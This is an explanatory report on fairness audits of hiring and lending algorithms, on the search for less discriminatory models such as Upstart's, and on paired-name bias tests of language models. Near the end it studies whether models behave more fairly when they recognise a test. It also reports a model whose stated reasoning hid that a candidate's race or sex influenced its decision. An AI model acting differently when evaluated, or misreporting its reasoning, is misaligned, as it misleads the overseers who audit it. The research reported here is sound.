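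Raghavan and Kim want developers to measure accuracy within each group before release, and to check that people with the same score have the same outcomes regardless of group. They also argue that passing an audit should not protect a company from later legal challenges. The extra measurements would have been difficult for pymetrics. If an employer supplied 80 successful employees and a tenth were Black, the accuracy figure for Black employees would be based on eight people. Employers were also sometimes unwilling to reveal their employees' race.

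Defenders of the test can reply that an imperfect check is better than none, and Raghavan and Kim themselves make much of the case for it. Because a parity test uses no outcome labels, prejudiced labels cannot distort it. This mattered at pymetrics, where the labels depended on which employees an employer considered successful. The four-fifths requirement also forces developers to look for alternative models, and often several predict about equally well but have different gaps in selection rates between groups. In the Northeastern audit, this requirement stopped or corrected the models trained on deliberately biased groups of employees.

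This is a convincing reason to keep the test, as Raghavan and Kim would, alongside their other measures, but it doesn't justify relying on a pass once real people start applying. About 89% of the positions tested had no confirmed adverse impact on Black applicants, though nobody knows what the figure would have been without the release test.

Checking again after release would have taken little extra work, since pymetrics already had the scores and the race of many applicants. Detecting a gap between selection rates of 58% and 29% takes about 45 people per group, by the sample-size formula for comparing two rates. The average position had about 86 applicants who reported that they were Black, so a gap that wide would often have been detectable about halfway through the applications.

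## Searching for a less discriminatory rule in lending

pymetrics retrained its hiring models until they passed a selection-rate test. Some lenders search more widely. They train many models and look for one that predicts about as well as the current model but leaves a smaller gap between groups. Lawyers call such a model a less discriminatory alternative, and the last step of a disparate-impact claim depends on whether one exists.

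### Many models with nearly the same accuracy

Two models can each be right about 80 of 100 applicants and wrong about a different 20. If one model's wrong refusals fall mostly on Group A and the other's fall evenly, the two are equally accurate but treat the groups differently. Computer scientists call this model multiplicity. This happens because recorded facts never fully predict who will repay, and many of them contain overlapping information. Small choices in training, such as which inputs to include or which random numbers start the process, therefore change which applicants the model gets wrong.

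With some effort, developers can almost certainly find a model that discriminates less than the one they started with, according to *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024). Finding the least discriminatory one is much harder. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) points out that developers can compare models only on the labelled data they have, so they never see everyone on whom the models would disagree. It also describes two credit-scoring models that made identical predictions, although gender influenced one and the other relied on income and tax history. Comparing approval rates would not reveal that difference, so a lender also has to check what information its model uses.

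### How a search works

Suppose the invented bank now records forty facts about each borrower. It divides its past borrowers into three sets, one for training, one for comparing models, and one that it does not use until the end.

The bank can produce variants by dropping inputs, or by giving extra weight in training to Group A's reliable borrowers, so that mistakes about them count for more. It can also change what the training program tries to minimise. Ordinary training minimises prediction error. With a fairness term, the program minimises

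prediction error + λ × gap between the groups' average scores

The bank sets λ. When λ is zero, the program produces the ordinary model, and as λ rises, it allows more error to make the gap smaller. The program needs each past borrower's group to calculate the gap, but the finished model does not use that information.

The bank then plots every variant on a graph, with accuracy on one axis and the impact ratio on the other. It can discard any variant if another has both higher accuracy and a higher ratio. Say that three models remain, with these results for 1,000 comparison borrowers from each group:

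| Model | Correct decisions | Approved, Group A | Approved, Group B | Impact ratio | Defaulters approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X: all inputs | 1,740 (87.0%) | 510 | 800 | 0.64 | 135 |
| Y: three inputs dropped | 1,730 (86.5%) | 555 | 775 | 0.72 | 150 |
| Z: fairness term | 1,680 (84.0%) | 650 | 770 | 0.84 | 220 |

Before the search, the bank decided to accept a loss of at most one percentage point of accuracy. That limit excludes Z but allows Y, which is half a point less accurate than X. Even this difference may be due to chance, because X and Y disagree on only 160 borrowers, with X right on 85 and Y right on 75. If the models were equally accurate, a split at least that uneven would occur nearly half the time.

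Accuracy is a crude measure of the bank's potential losses, however, because it treats refusing a repayer and approving a defaulter as equal mistakes. Y approves 15 more defaulters than X and only five more repayers. If each default costs $2,000, Y costs the bank up to $30,000 more than X per 2,000 applicants, so the bank might prefer to set its limit in dollars.

Finally, the bank tests X and Y on the borrowers it set aside. X again has a ratio of 0.64, but Y's falls from 0.72 to 0.69. Some drop is normal, because the bank picked Y partly for its high ratio, and some of that was luck. The bank should report the improvement as 0.05, not 0.08.

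### The monitoring of Upstart

Lenders rarely publish such searches. The most detailed public account concerns Upstart, an online platform whose machine-learning model helps banks and investors approve and price consumer loans, based partly on applicants' education. In February 2020 an advocacy group, the Student Borrower Protection Center, reported that lenders charged graduates of Black and Hispanic-serving colleges more than otherwise similar applicants. Upstart disputed this. In December 2020 Upstart, the Center and a civil rights organisation, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, appointed the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. Two other firms, Sentrana and BLDS, worked with Relman Colfax.

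*Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024), the last of monitor Relman Colfax's four public reports, says that before testing began, Upstart stopped grouping colleges by their students' average admission-test scores and grouped them by graduates' average income instead. Upstart also adjusted the figures so that minority-serving colleges as a whole ranked equal to the rest.

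The monitor found no sign that any single input was standing in for race. But Black applicants' approval rate was less than 0.90 times that of white applicants, and the monitor had set 0.90 as the threshold for starting a search. The exact ratio is withheld from the public reports, and the monitor had to estimate applicants' race. Relman Colfax stressed that such a gap does not prove a violation and is not unusual in credit models. Upstart called it "an industry-wide challenge driven by decades of racial inequities" (National Mortgage News, *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*). That history may well explain why a gap exists, but a lender has to search for alternatives to find out whether its own gap could be narrower.

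The third report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022), describes the search. The monitor tried many combinations of Upstart's inputs and adjusted the training settings. It ruled out alternatives that would create a substantial new gap for another group or significantly worsen an existing one. It also ruled out most of the models it trained because their errors were too large or they did not improve approval ratios, and it examined two more closely.

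| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in Upstart's error measure | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Approval ratios | Better for Black and Hispanic applicants | At least 0.90 for every group tested |
| Applicants accepting a loan | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Lenders' and investors' expected profit | −3.6% | −12.2% |

Upstart would have gained from either model because it earns a fee on each accepted loan, while its partners would have borne the losses. The profit estimates treat the existing model's forecasts as exactly right, which favours that model. Model 2 predicted default as well as the existing model did, so its extra error probably came from predicting early repayment, which Upstart's measure also covers.

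The monitor, Relman Colfax, would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart updated its own model before the analysis was finished. The monitor therefore advised the company to run the same kind of search on later versions.

### How much accuracy must a lender give up?

Upstart accepted nearly all of the monitor's advice except its standard for an acceptable loss of accuracy. The monitor calculated that the existing model's average error would typically vary by 10 points from one set of validation data to another, so it treated any alternative within 10 points as accurate enough. The monitor reasoned that Upstart had already accepted that much uncertainty when it adopted the model. Upstart instead tested both models on the same borrowers and measured the difference directly. It objected that the monitor's approach would "unacceptably compromise the accuracy of its models", according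 to a joint announcement on Upstart's website.

Upstart's comparison better shows whether one model is less accurate than another. Some batches of borrowers are hard for any model to predict, and subtracting one model's error from the other's removes that shared difficulty. A model that does 5 points worse on every batch is clearly less accurate, even if both models' errors vary by 30 points between batches. The monitor's allowance also depends on how much the lender tests. With 15 measurements instead of five, the allowance would shrink from 10 points to about 5, so a lender that tested more would have to give up less accuracy.

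But the monitor mainly argued that a real difference can still be too small to matter. Its best evidence came from a pair of simplified models trained on loans made before December 2018. The less discriminatory model was 8.9 points worse on held-out loans from the same period. On loans from early 2019 it was only 0.4 points worse, and it did better in two of five batches. This is one experiment, and the later loans were not entirely new to the less discriminatory model, because the monitor had used data up to 2021 to choose which inputs to drop. However, Upstart typically considered a one-point improvement large enough to justify a model update, which suggests that 4.8 points mattered to the company.

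An alternative will usually fail a requirement of equal accuracy, if only slightly, because developers have already tuned the existing model to score well on the chosen measure. Relman Colfax warned that lenders under this requirement would rarely if ever adopt an alternative, and that even elaborate testing could become "window-dressing". Some lenders avoid the dispute by allowing an alternative the same loss of accuracy they would tolerate in a model already in use. If they would keep using a model whose accuracy measure had fallen by 5%, they also accept an alternative that is up to 5% worse.

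The monitor knew of no court ruling on comparable facts and conceded that a court might side with Upstart. The monitoring ended in March 2024 without agreement. Upstart had adopted the 0.90 threshold for starting a search, but planned to use its newest search method only below 0.80, citing operational costs. The monitor did not verify Upstart's claim that the company's own approach could substantially reduce disparities.

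### Testing whether a fairer rule exists at no cost

A lender accused of disparate impact may reply that no fairer rule would serve its business as well. *Testing the Fairness-Improvability of Algorithms* (Auerbach, Liang and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to test that claim against data. The test starts by assuming that no available rule narrows the gap between groups without losing accuracy for at least one of them.

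The analyst splits the data at random and uses one part to find a promising alternative rule, by any search method. The analyst then uses the other part to measure whether the alternative is fairer and no less accurate. Finally, the analyst resamples that second part many times to estimate how large an improvement chance could produce, and calculates a p-value from the results.

The result can depend on how the data are split, so the analyst repeats the procedure with new random splits and takes the median p-value. To keep the risk of a false alarm to at most 5%, the analyst requires a median below 2.5%. If no fairer rule existed, each split would have at most a 2.5% chance of producing a p-value below 2.5%. The chance that at least half the splits would do so is therefore at most 5%, even though they all reuse the same people.

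Auerbach and colleagues applied the test to the data that Obermeyer and colleagues had used to study the US health program. They found strong evidence that another rule could be both fairer and more accurate. Fairness could be greatly improved with no loss of accuracy, but large gains in accuracy required some loss of fairness.

A positive result is persuasive because the analyst checks the alternative on people whose data were not used to select it. A negative result is weaker because a poor search or a small sample can miss a fairer rule. The test also requires true outcomes, which a lender lacks for the people it refused. It does not settle the Upstart dispute, which was about alternatives with somewhat lower measured accuracy.

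### Gains that vanish on new data

Anyone can write a rule that beats a lender's model on past records. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) gives the extreme example of a rule that approves exactly those past borrowers who repaid and then approves every later applicant. This rule would be perfectly accurate on the old data and have no gap in approval rates between groups on the new data, but it would be useless to a lender. A very flexible model can do something similar, less obviously, by memorising its training records.

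This matters in court, where a challenger may have seen all the data, leaving none for a fresh test. Laufer and colleagues therefore propose that an alternative should count only if one can reasonably expect it to be at least as accurate on future applicants, with a significantly smaller gap between groups. A complicated model that narrowly beats a simple one on old records would deserve suspicion.

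A related problem can arise when a lender picks arbitrarily between two models that looked equally good before release, and a year of live decisions then suggests that the rejected model would have had a smaller gap. Laufer and colleagues think it is fairer to judge the lender's past conduct on the pre-release data, but better to use all the data when deciding which model it should use next. They leave open how a court should reconcile the two.

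Laufer and colleagues also examine two excuses a lender might offer for not searching. One is that narrowing the gap in approval rates must reduce accuracy when groups have different base rates of default. In the invented bank's original test, a perfect forecaster would refuse 500 people in Group A and 200 in Group B. Equalising the approval rates would take 300 wrong decisions, leaving 85% of the 2,000 decisions correct, so the excuse fails for any rule that is right less than 85% of the time. The bank's original rule is right 86% of the time. A rule with the same number of errors, 280, could in principle have a gap of 2 points instead of 30, but nobody could build it without knowing who would default. The calculation shows only that different base rates do not by themselves make a wide gap necessary. Laufer and colleagues prove a version of this result for a measure that weighs the two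 kinds of error, and find that the limit base rates impose rarely matters at realistic levels of accuracy.

The other excuse is that the search is too hard for a computer. Finding the least discriminatory rule is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. But Laufer and colleagues prove that a method can get close to the best rule when the lender has full information about the population.

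A simple search can also work in practice. Using US census data, researchers retrained a model up to 100 times on random resamples and chose the version with the smallest gap between groups on separate evaluation data. When they tested the chosen models on a third set of people, the gap shrank on average as the number of attempts grew, with no loss of usefulness. But with more attempts, the chosen model was less often the best one for that third set. A lender can therefore expect some improvement from such a search, though usually less than the evaluation data suggest.

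### US credit rules in late 2026

For decades, federal credit rules gave lenders a legal reason to run these searches. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination in lending, and since 1977 the regulation that implements it had recognised disparate impact, under the name "effects test". The official commentary warned that a practice could be illegal if a lender's need could "reasonably be achieved as well by means that are less disparate in their impact". Upstart and its monitor in effect disagreed about what "as well" means.

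The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the effects test from Regulation B in a final rule published on 22 April 2026. The rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), states that the Act "does not authorize disparate-impact liability". The CFPB reasons that the Act lacks the references to effects that the Supreme Court has found in other discrimination laws, and that the old regulation relied solely on the Act's legislative history. That history does favour the old reading, since a 1976 Senate report said courts and agencies were "free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices". The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether the Act authorizes disparate-impact liability.

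The rule took effect on 21 July 2026, and it is unclear whether courts will accept the agency's interpretation, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026). *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers challenged the rule in federal court on 29 October. The Legal Defense Fund, a party to the Upstart monitoring, and the National Consumer Law Center represent them. The suit is the second against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

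The rule also restricts special-purpose credit programmes, which lenders use to reach groups that would otherwise struggle to borrow. Lenders may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to define who qualifies, according to the CFPB's summary in *12 CFR Part 1002*. During the impasse, Upstart had proposed a programme of this general kind, with lower rates based on applicants' neighbourhoods, but the monitor and the two advocacy groups declined to endorse it.

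Mortgage lenders still have a reason under federal law to search for a less discriminatory rule, because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims. For car loans and most other consumer credit, the pressure to search now comes mainly from state law. The CFPB has told Congress that it no longer uses disparate impact in supervision or enforcement, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Lenders still need the monitor's other check, on what each input contributes, because using an input as a stand-in for race counts as intentional discrimination (Financial Services Perspectives, 2026).

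## Paired-input tests of language models that judge people

Upstart's monitor could measure accuracy because it had records of which past borrowers had repaid. An employer that uses a general language model to screen CVs usually has no comparable records. The model's developer did not train it on the employer's past hires, and the employer may never have advertised the job before. Each new prompt also creates a new decision rule, because the instructions affect whom the model recommends.

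A paired-input test works even when outcome data are missing. The tester gives the model two applications that differ only in a sign of group membership, usually the name, and compares the answers. Both versions deserve the same answer, so the tester doesn't need to know whether the applicant deserves an interview. The test also needs no data on real people's race or sex, because the tester chooses the names.

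Paired-input testing comes from audit studies of human employers. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports that in a 2004 study by the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, employers in Boston and Chicago called back applicants with distinctively White names about 50% more often than those with distinctively Black names, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points. Kline, Rose and Walters later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies and found a gap of 1.6 points after adjusting for employer and occupation.

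### From a template to a confidence interval

Gao and colleagues ran the same kind of test on 14 language models. They collected 6,006 real adverts for entry-level US jobs and wrote four candidate profiles for each, with invented schools and past employers. They made two copies of every profile, one with a distinctively Black name and one with a distinctively White name. They prompted each model to act as a hiring manager and answer only "yes" or "no" on whether to give the candidate a phone interview.

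The researchers set the models to give their most likely answer every time. Chatbots on the web usually lack this setting, so testers repeat each request. Webster submitted every résumé at least three times, each time in a new chat. For one weak résumé, a version of Google's Gemini gave scores whose standard deviation was 29.5% of their average. A tester who ran each version of a résumé only once could easily mistake such variation for bias.

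For GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, Gao and colleagues had 24,024 pairs. In 953 of them only the White-named candidate got a "yes", and in 443 only the Black-named one did. The gap is (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names. If b and c are those two counts and n is the number of pairs, the standard error is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) ÷ n

which gives 0.155 points here. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 1.82 to 2.43 points. Gao and colleagues got the same interval by resampling whole adverts, a safer method because the four pairs for one advert are not fully independent.

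Pairing makes the test much more sensitive. By a similar calculation, about 1,000 independent pairs would give the test 80% power to detect this gap. If the employer instead compared unrelated applicants, half of whom passed, it would need about 8,700 people per group, because differences in their qualifications would add noise.

### How realistic details changed the results

*Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) reported an early large test by the AI company Anthropic. The researchers had a language model write templates for decisions such as making a job offer or granting a visa, and kept 70 in which "yes" was good for the person concerned. They filled in each template with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five races, which produced 9,450 prompts for Claude 2.0, Anthropic's model at the time.

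The researchers measured the probability of the model answering "yes" and converted it to log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of "yes" to the chance of "no". On this scale, a rise from 50% to 73% counts about the same as a rise from 95% to 98%, so a gap can still show up when the model approves nearly everyone. Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and people of other races over a 60-year-old white man, and was less favourable to older people. The race gaps were smaller when the prompt gave a name instead of stating the person's race.

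Adding a sentence to the prompt, such as a statement that discrimination was illegal, removed most of the gaps. With the best additions, the decisions still correlated closely with the original ones. This suggested a simple remedy, but Tamkin and colleagues cautioned that they had tested only paragraph-long descriptions, whereas real users might supply full résumés.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested that remedy under more realistic conditions. They used real résumés of information technology workers, varied the names and pronouns, and always included one of four instructions against bias. With a simple prompt, the gaps were at most about 2 points. They then added a company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With Meta's description, the gap for the open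 model Mistral Small rose to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction.

The effects were hard to predict. Asking for brief reasoning before the answer removed the gaps in those three models, but adding an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought them back. Every gap favoured Black and female candidates. Deleting the passages about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

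Stricter judging may explain part of the change. With the simple prompt, the four open models accepted 86–95% of candidates, so there were few close decisions that a name could change. With the realistic prompt, they accepted 40–83%. Strictness probably isn't the whole explanation, since even the model that still accepted 83% had developed a gap. An employer with few interview slots would be closer to the realistic-prompt condition.

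The models' reasoning did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés where Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or sex, and its reasoning never mentioned either. On one résumé, the model treated a military background as a sign of discipline when the candidate was named "Tamika Williams" and as a possible poor fit when the name was "Todd Baker".

Hiding the names would not be enough either. When the researchers added membership of a college's alumni network to anonymous résumés, models favoured candidates from historically Black colleges. Changing the model's internal calculations was more effective. The researchers took the difference between the average internal values for Black and White candidates as the direction that represented race, then moved every candidate's values to the midpoint along it. They did the same for sex. The remaining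 gaps were below 2.5 points. The method requires access to the model's internals, and as a side effect it raised one model's acceptance rate from 54% to 67%.

### What the 2026 studies found

The table shows some of Gao and colleagues' results, in percentage points. A negative number means that the model favoured Black or female candidates.

| Model | White rate minus Black rate | Male rate minus female rate |
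|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.12 | 1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No significant gap | −5.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | −0.14 | 0.11 |

None of the 13 models released since 2024 significantly favoured White names. The largest gap in favour of Black names was 3.01 points, in a small Llama model. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to prevent bias first overcorrected and then improved. This is plausible, but they did not examine how developers trained the models, and only one of the 14 models was released in 2023. Claude 2.0, also released that year, already favoured non-white people in Anthropic's test, so the change may have had as much to do with the developer as with the date.

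Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They sent 40,726 requests for ratings, yes-or-no decisions and rankings in hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction. In hiring, shortlisting rates for Black and White names differed by 0.2 points, with a confidence interval from 0.5 points in favour of White names to 0.2 in favour of Black names.

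They also checked whether their method could find a gap by planting artificial ones in the triage rankings. It measured a large planted gap of 0.5 as 0.48 and a planted gap of 0.1 as 0.08, which was too uncertain to tell from zero. The test is therefore good evidence against large gaps in these conditions, but it used only 12 basic applications in each field.

Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, likewise found little or no bias based on names in four models. The names they tested included Indian surnames associated with different castes, as well as names signalling race and ethnicity.

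Results can differ when models produce other outputs, such as salary estimates. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, asked five mostly older models to estimate a salary for 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions for six racial or ethnic groups. On average, every model gave the male versions higher salaries, by 0.98% to 2.82%. But the versions also contained stereotypical descriptions, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. In a follow-up with 300 résumés, the researchers varied the descriptions separately from the name, title and pronouns. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap, and the descriptions accounted for the rest.

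In recent models, changing only the name seems to produce small gaps when the prompt is short and simple. Neither Gao and colleagues nor Vohra and Ravikiran used the long company descriptions that revealed larger gaps in 2025, so their results do not show that the problem has gone away.

### Equal scores from a screener that cannot judge competence

A program that gave every applicant 90 out of 100 would pass any paired-input test. Webster's study of eight AI services in mid-2025 suggests this is a practical concern. Its bias test used three invented résumés, for a finance manager, an HR manager and a bank call-centre manager applying for a senior fraud job. The fast version of xAI's Grok gave the first two exactly the same average score whichever name was on them.

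To check competence, Webster removed the names and scored each résumé for all three jobs. A competent screener should give the highest score to the résumé that fits the job. The table shows the scores for the HR job.

| Résumé | ChatGPT, fast version | Grok, fast version |
|---|---|---|
| HR manager | 83 | 92 |
| Bank call-centre manager | 61 | 92 |
| Finance manager | 24 | 89 |

A second check used two résumés from service-industry workers with no experience in finance. One was ordinary, and the other was full of financial terms used meaninglessly, such as a mention of overhearing conversations about working capital. Grok scored the ordinary résumé 15 and the other 92 for a finance director job. ChatGPT gave both low scores and described the second as satirical or incoherent.

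Grok did respond to some differences, as its score of 15 shows. It also scored the weakest of the three original résumés 0.6 to 4.8 points lower with a name than without one. It therefore appeared neutral only on résumés that it rated highly almost regardless of the job. These versions are now old, and three résumés are a small sample, but the check is cheap and any employer can repeat it with its own adverts.

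Roy and colleagues built a more thorough version, with 210 résumés for 14 jobs. Each résumé had a known combination of required and preferred qualifications, and 15 experts reviewed the job descriptions and the intended order of the candidates. Numerical scores generally reflected changes in qualifications better than pass-or-fail answers did, so an employer that asks only for "yes" or "no" may lose information about competence as well as bias.

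### What a name signals

A name can suggest education, income and citizenship as well as race, so a model's lower score for one name may reflect social class rather than race. The cause matters to anyone trying to correct the model, even though the applicant loses the interview either way. Using many names reduces the influence of any single one, and Keita and colleagues used at least 670 full names for each group.

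The signal of an applicant's group can also be too weak. Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the applicant's group in 504 of their résumé versions. The models were nearly always right about the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions, which also mentioned languages or associations. They identified only 48% of the Native American versions and 8% of the White ones, and for most of the rest they answered that they could not tell. If a model does not recognise a group, equal scores are weak evidence of how it would treat applicants whose background is clearer.

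The more serious limitation is that a paired-input test holds everything else equal, while real groups of applicants differ in other ways. Suppose a screener marks applicants down for career breaks. It would give a man and a woman with the same break the same score and pass the test. But if the women applying were more likely than the men to have taken breaks, it would still reject women at a higher rate. Paired inputs are therefore better at detecting disparate treatment than disparate impact, and an employer still needs to compare selection rates among its real applicants.

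### Sensitivity to wording, order and format

Audits of the same models have often reached opposite conclusions, and the format of the question may be one reason. In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) asked 14 models to judge requests for charity. The models favoured people from ethnic minorities when rating requests one at a time, but put some of those groups slightly lower when ranking requests side by side.

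Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and triage but did not find it. Their data were precise enough to rule out a ranking penalty as large as Lukk's in hiring, but not in lending or triage. The order of the candidates mattered at least as much as race, with the first candidate listed gaining an average of 0.11 places. Roy and colleagues also found that order affected which of two résumés a model chose. Testers can balance the order across many prompts, but that does not help an applicant who is listed second and ranked only once.

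Rewording the instructions initially seemed to reverse one of Vohra and Ravikiran's results. They noticed that, in that part of the experiment, the Black names had ended up on weaker applications. When they compared names on the same applications, the effect of the wording shrank from 0.32 points to 0.01. Some reported sensitivity to prompts may come from similar mistakes in test design, but such mistakes would not explain the results of Karvonen and Marks, who compared identical résumés.

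### Testing the system that people will use

The best response to these objections is to run the test under the conditions of use. *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues, 2024) recommends this. In one of its examples, a language model summarises résumés for a hiring manager. The researchers generated 250 résumés for a social worker's job and gave each one, in turn, a White, a Black, an Asian and a Hispanic name. Five small models then wrote the summaries.

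A common test of a summary counts the words and phrases it shares with a reference summary. On this test, each model scored about the same for all four groups, and Llama 2 scored highest. The researchers then had another language model act as the hiring manager. With Llama 2's summaries, it invited White candidates about 5 percentage points more often than Black or Hispanic ones. With Gemma 2's, the largest gap was below 2 points. When Llama 2 summarised the résumés without names and the researchers added the names afterwards, the gap shrank considerably, so most of the bias probably came from the summaries.

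Zollo and colleagues acknowledge that a simulated manager may not behave like a human one, but the example still shows that a tester can measure the wrong output. They suggest also comparing the length and tone of the summaries and how often they mention qualities the job requires. Gemma 2 did better than Llama 2 on all of these measures, so an employer that checked them might have chosen Gemma 2.

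To match the conditions of use, an employer has to test with its own prompt, adverts and cut-off, and test again whenever it changes the prompt or the model. Since the test needs no outcome labels, a thousand pairs cost little more than the fee for running the model. The results apply only to the jobs and kinds of résumé tested, and they do not show how recruiters would act on the model's recommendations.

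### Do models behave differently because they recognise a fairness test?

Two résumés that are identical except for the name look like a test, and Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) point out in *EvalDetectBench* that recent models can often recognise an evaluation. If models are more careful about bias when they recognise one, the results would make them look fairer than they are.

In Lukk's charity experiment, models divided $10,000 among several people. In some prompts, the requests were identical except for the names. In others, the people's circumstances also differed, which disguised the comparison, and Lukk balanced names and circumstances across many prompts. The average gap between racial groups was $36 when the requests were identical and $121 when the comparison was disguised. This suggests that models may treat groups more equally when they recognize a test, but identical requests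 are a good reason to divide the money equally whether or not a model recognizes one.

Vohra and Ravikiran tried to separate these explanations. Their models always ranked otherwise identical applications as ties, whether the names suggested different races or the applicants differed only in an irrelevant detail such as a hobby. This suggests that the models were responding to the identical content. However, when asked what the requests were for, the models described even the hobby version as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time, so recognizing the test could still have contributed to the ties.

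Experiments on other tasks have had mixed results on whether signs of a test change models' behaviour. In Gao and Kreiss (2025), *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, prompts that resembled a test of gender bias made six open models more likely to choose "they" and less likely to choose "he". *Value Leakage* (2026) describes a donation task in which models' own values influenced their answers, but much less when the models were told that the prompt was part of an evaluation. However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour.

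None of these studies shows that a model treated job applicants more equally because it detected a fairness test. An experiment could check this directly by keeping the applications and the question the same and varying only the signs that the request is a test. Simply telling the model that it is being tested would not be enough, because the announcement might act as an instruction to be careful. Until then, testers have good reason to include disguised comparisons, in which the applicants differ in more than their names.

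## Whether people who review individual decisions correct unfair ones

Paired-input tests measure a model's recommendations, but in many organisations a person can overrule them. Lawmakers often rely on this review to protect people from unfair rules. In experiments, reviewers' decisions have mostly kept the rule's bias, in one case even after an explicit warning about it. Recruiters at a Danish job portal did better, though perhaps partly because of the kinds of jobs they used the software for.

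### What one reviewer can see

A recruiter cannot see a gap between groups in any single file. If a rule invites 50% of men and 40% of women, reliably detecting the gap requires 388 people of each sex. A recruiter who checks 20 recommendations a day, half of them about women, would need 39 working days to see that many and would have to keep a tally.

Unequal treatment of one person can be just as hard to recognise when the observer cannot see how others are treated. Jakob, Shechter and colleagues (2026), in *On Bias in Detecting Bias*, give the example of someone who sees a civil servant being unfriendly to an immigrant but does not know how the same official treats everyone else. Likewise, a recruiter who reads a rejected woman's file cannot see what score a man with the same file would have got. Software could show her that score by rerunning the file with a man's name, but this could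 miss disparate impact, as any paired-input test could.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish two jobs. In real-time oversight, a person corrects single outputs before they do harm. In systemic oversight, somebody watches results over days or weeks and can have the system retrained or redesigned. They treat monitoring group fairness as part of systemic oversight, so an organisation that employs only case reviewers has nobody doing it.

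### Spotting an unfair decision and being ready to change it

A reviewer may leave an unfair decision in place because she did not recognise it as unfair, or because she suspected it was but did not feel sure enough to intervene. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) distinguishes these two causes using signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals such as a quiet tone. Sensitivity is the ability to tell unfair outputs from fair ones. Response bias is how readily a reviewer reports a problem, given the same evidence.

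In the standard version of the theory, a reviewer intervenes when the evidence of unfairness passes her personal threshold. Let H be the share of unfair decisions that she overrides and F the share of fair decisions that she overrides. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 69% becomes about 0.5 and 31% becomes about −0.5. d′ measures sensitivity, and a higher c means a more reluctant reviewer. The table shows three invented loan officers, each of whom checks 100 unfair refusals and 100 fair ones.

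| Officer | Unfair refusals reversed | Fair refusals reversed | Sensitivity (d′) | Reluctance (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 69 | 31 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Second | 31 | 7 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Third | 31 | 31 | 0 | 0.5 |

The second and third officers reverse the same number of unfair refusals, but the third is guessing. The second judges cases as well as the first but intervenes less often, perhaps because her manager questions every reversal. Training in how to spot unfairness might help the third officer, while the second mainly needs her manager's support.

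Measuring how often reviewers correct unfair decisions requires first defining an unfair decision, as Langer and colleagues point out. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) gives an example from hiring, in which a software provider adopts minimum selection rates for minority groups as its test of fairness. It is unclear whether the employer's reviewers would have to accept that test. A reviewer with a different idea of fairness would count different decisions as errors.

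Readiness to intervene can also depend on who the victim seems to be. Jakob and colleagues taught participants a company's rule for deciding who deserved a pay rise, then asked them to flag supervisors' decisions that looked biased. Participants' expectations about who usually suffers sex discrimination affected how readily they flagged a decision. Whether the decision denied or granted a rise also had a large effect on readiness, but only a small one on sensitivity. The supervisors were human, and people may judge software differently. But if loan officers were as reluctant to intervene for Group A as the second officer, and as willing for Group B as the first, they would correct 31% of unfair refusals in Group A and 69% in Group B, despite being equally good at recognising them in both.

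### Professionals who knew that the AI might discriminate

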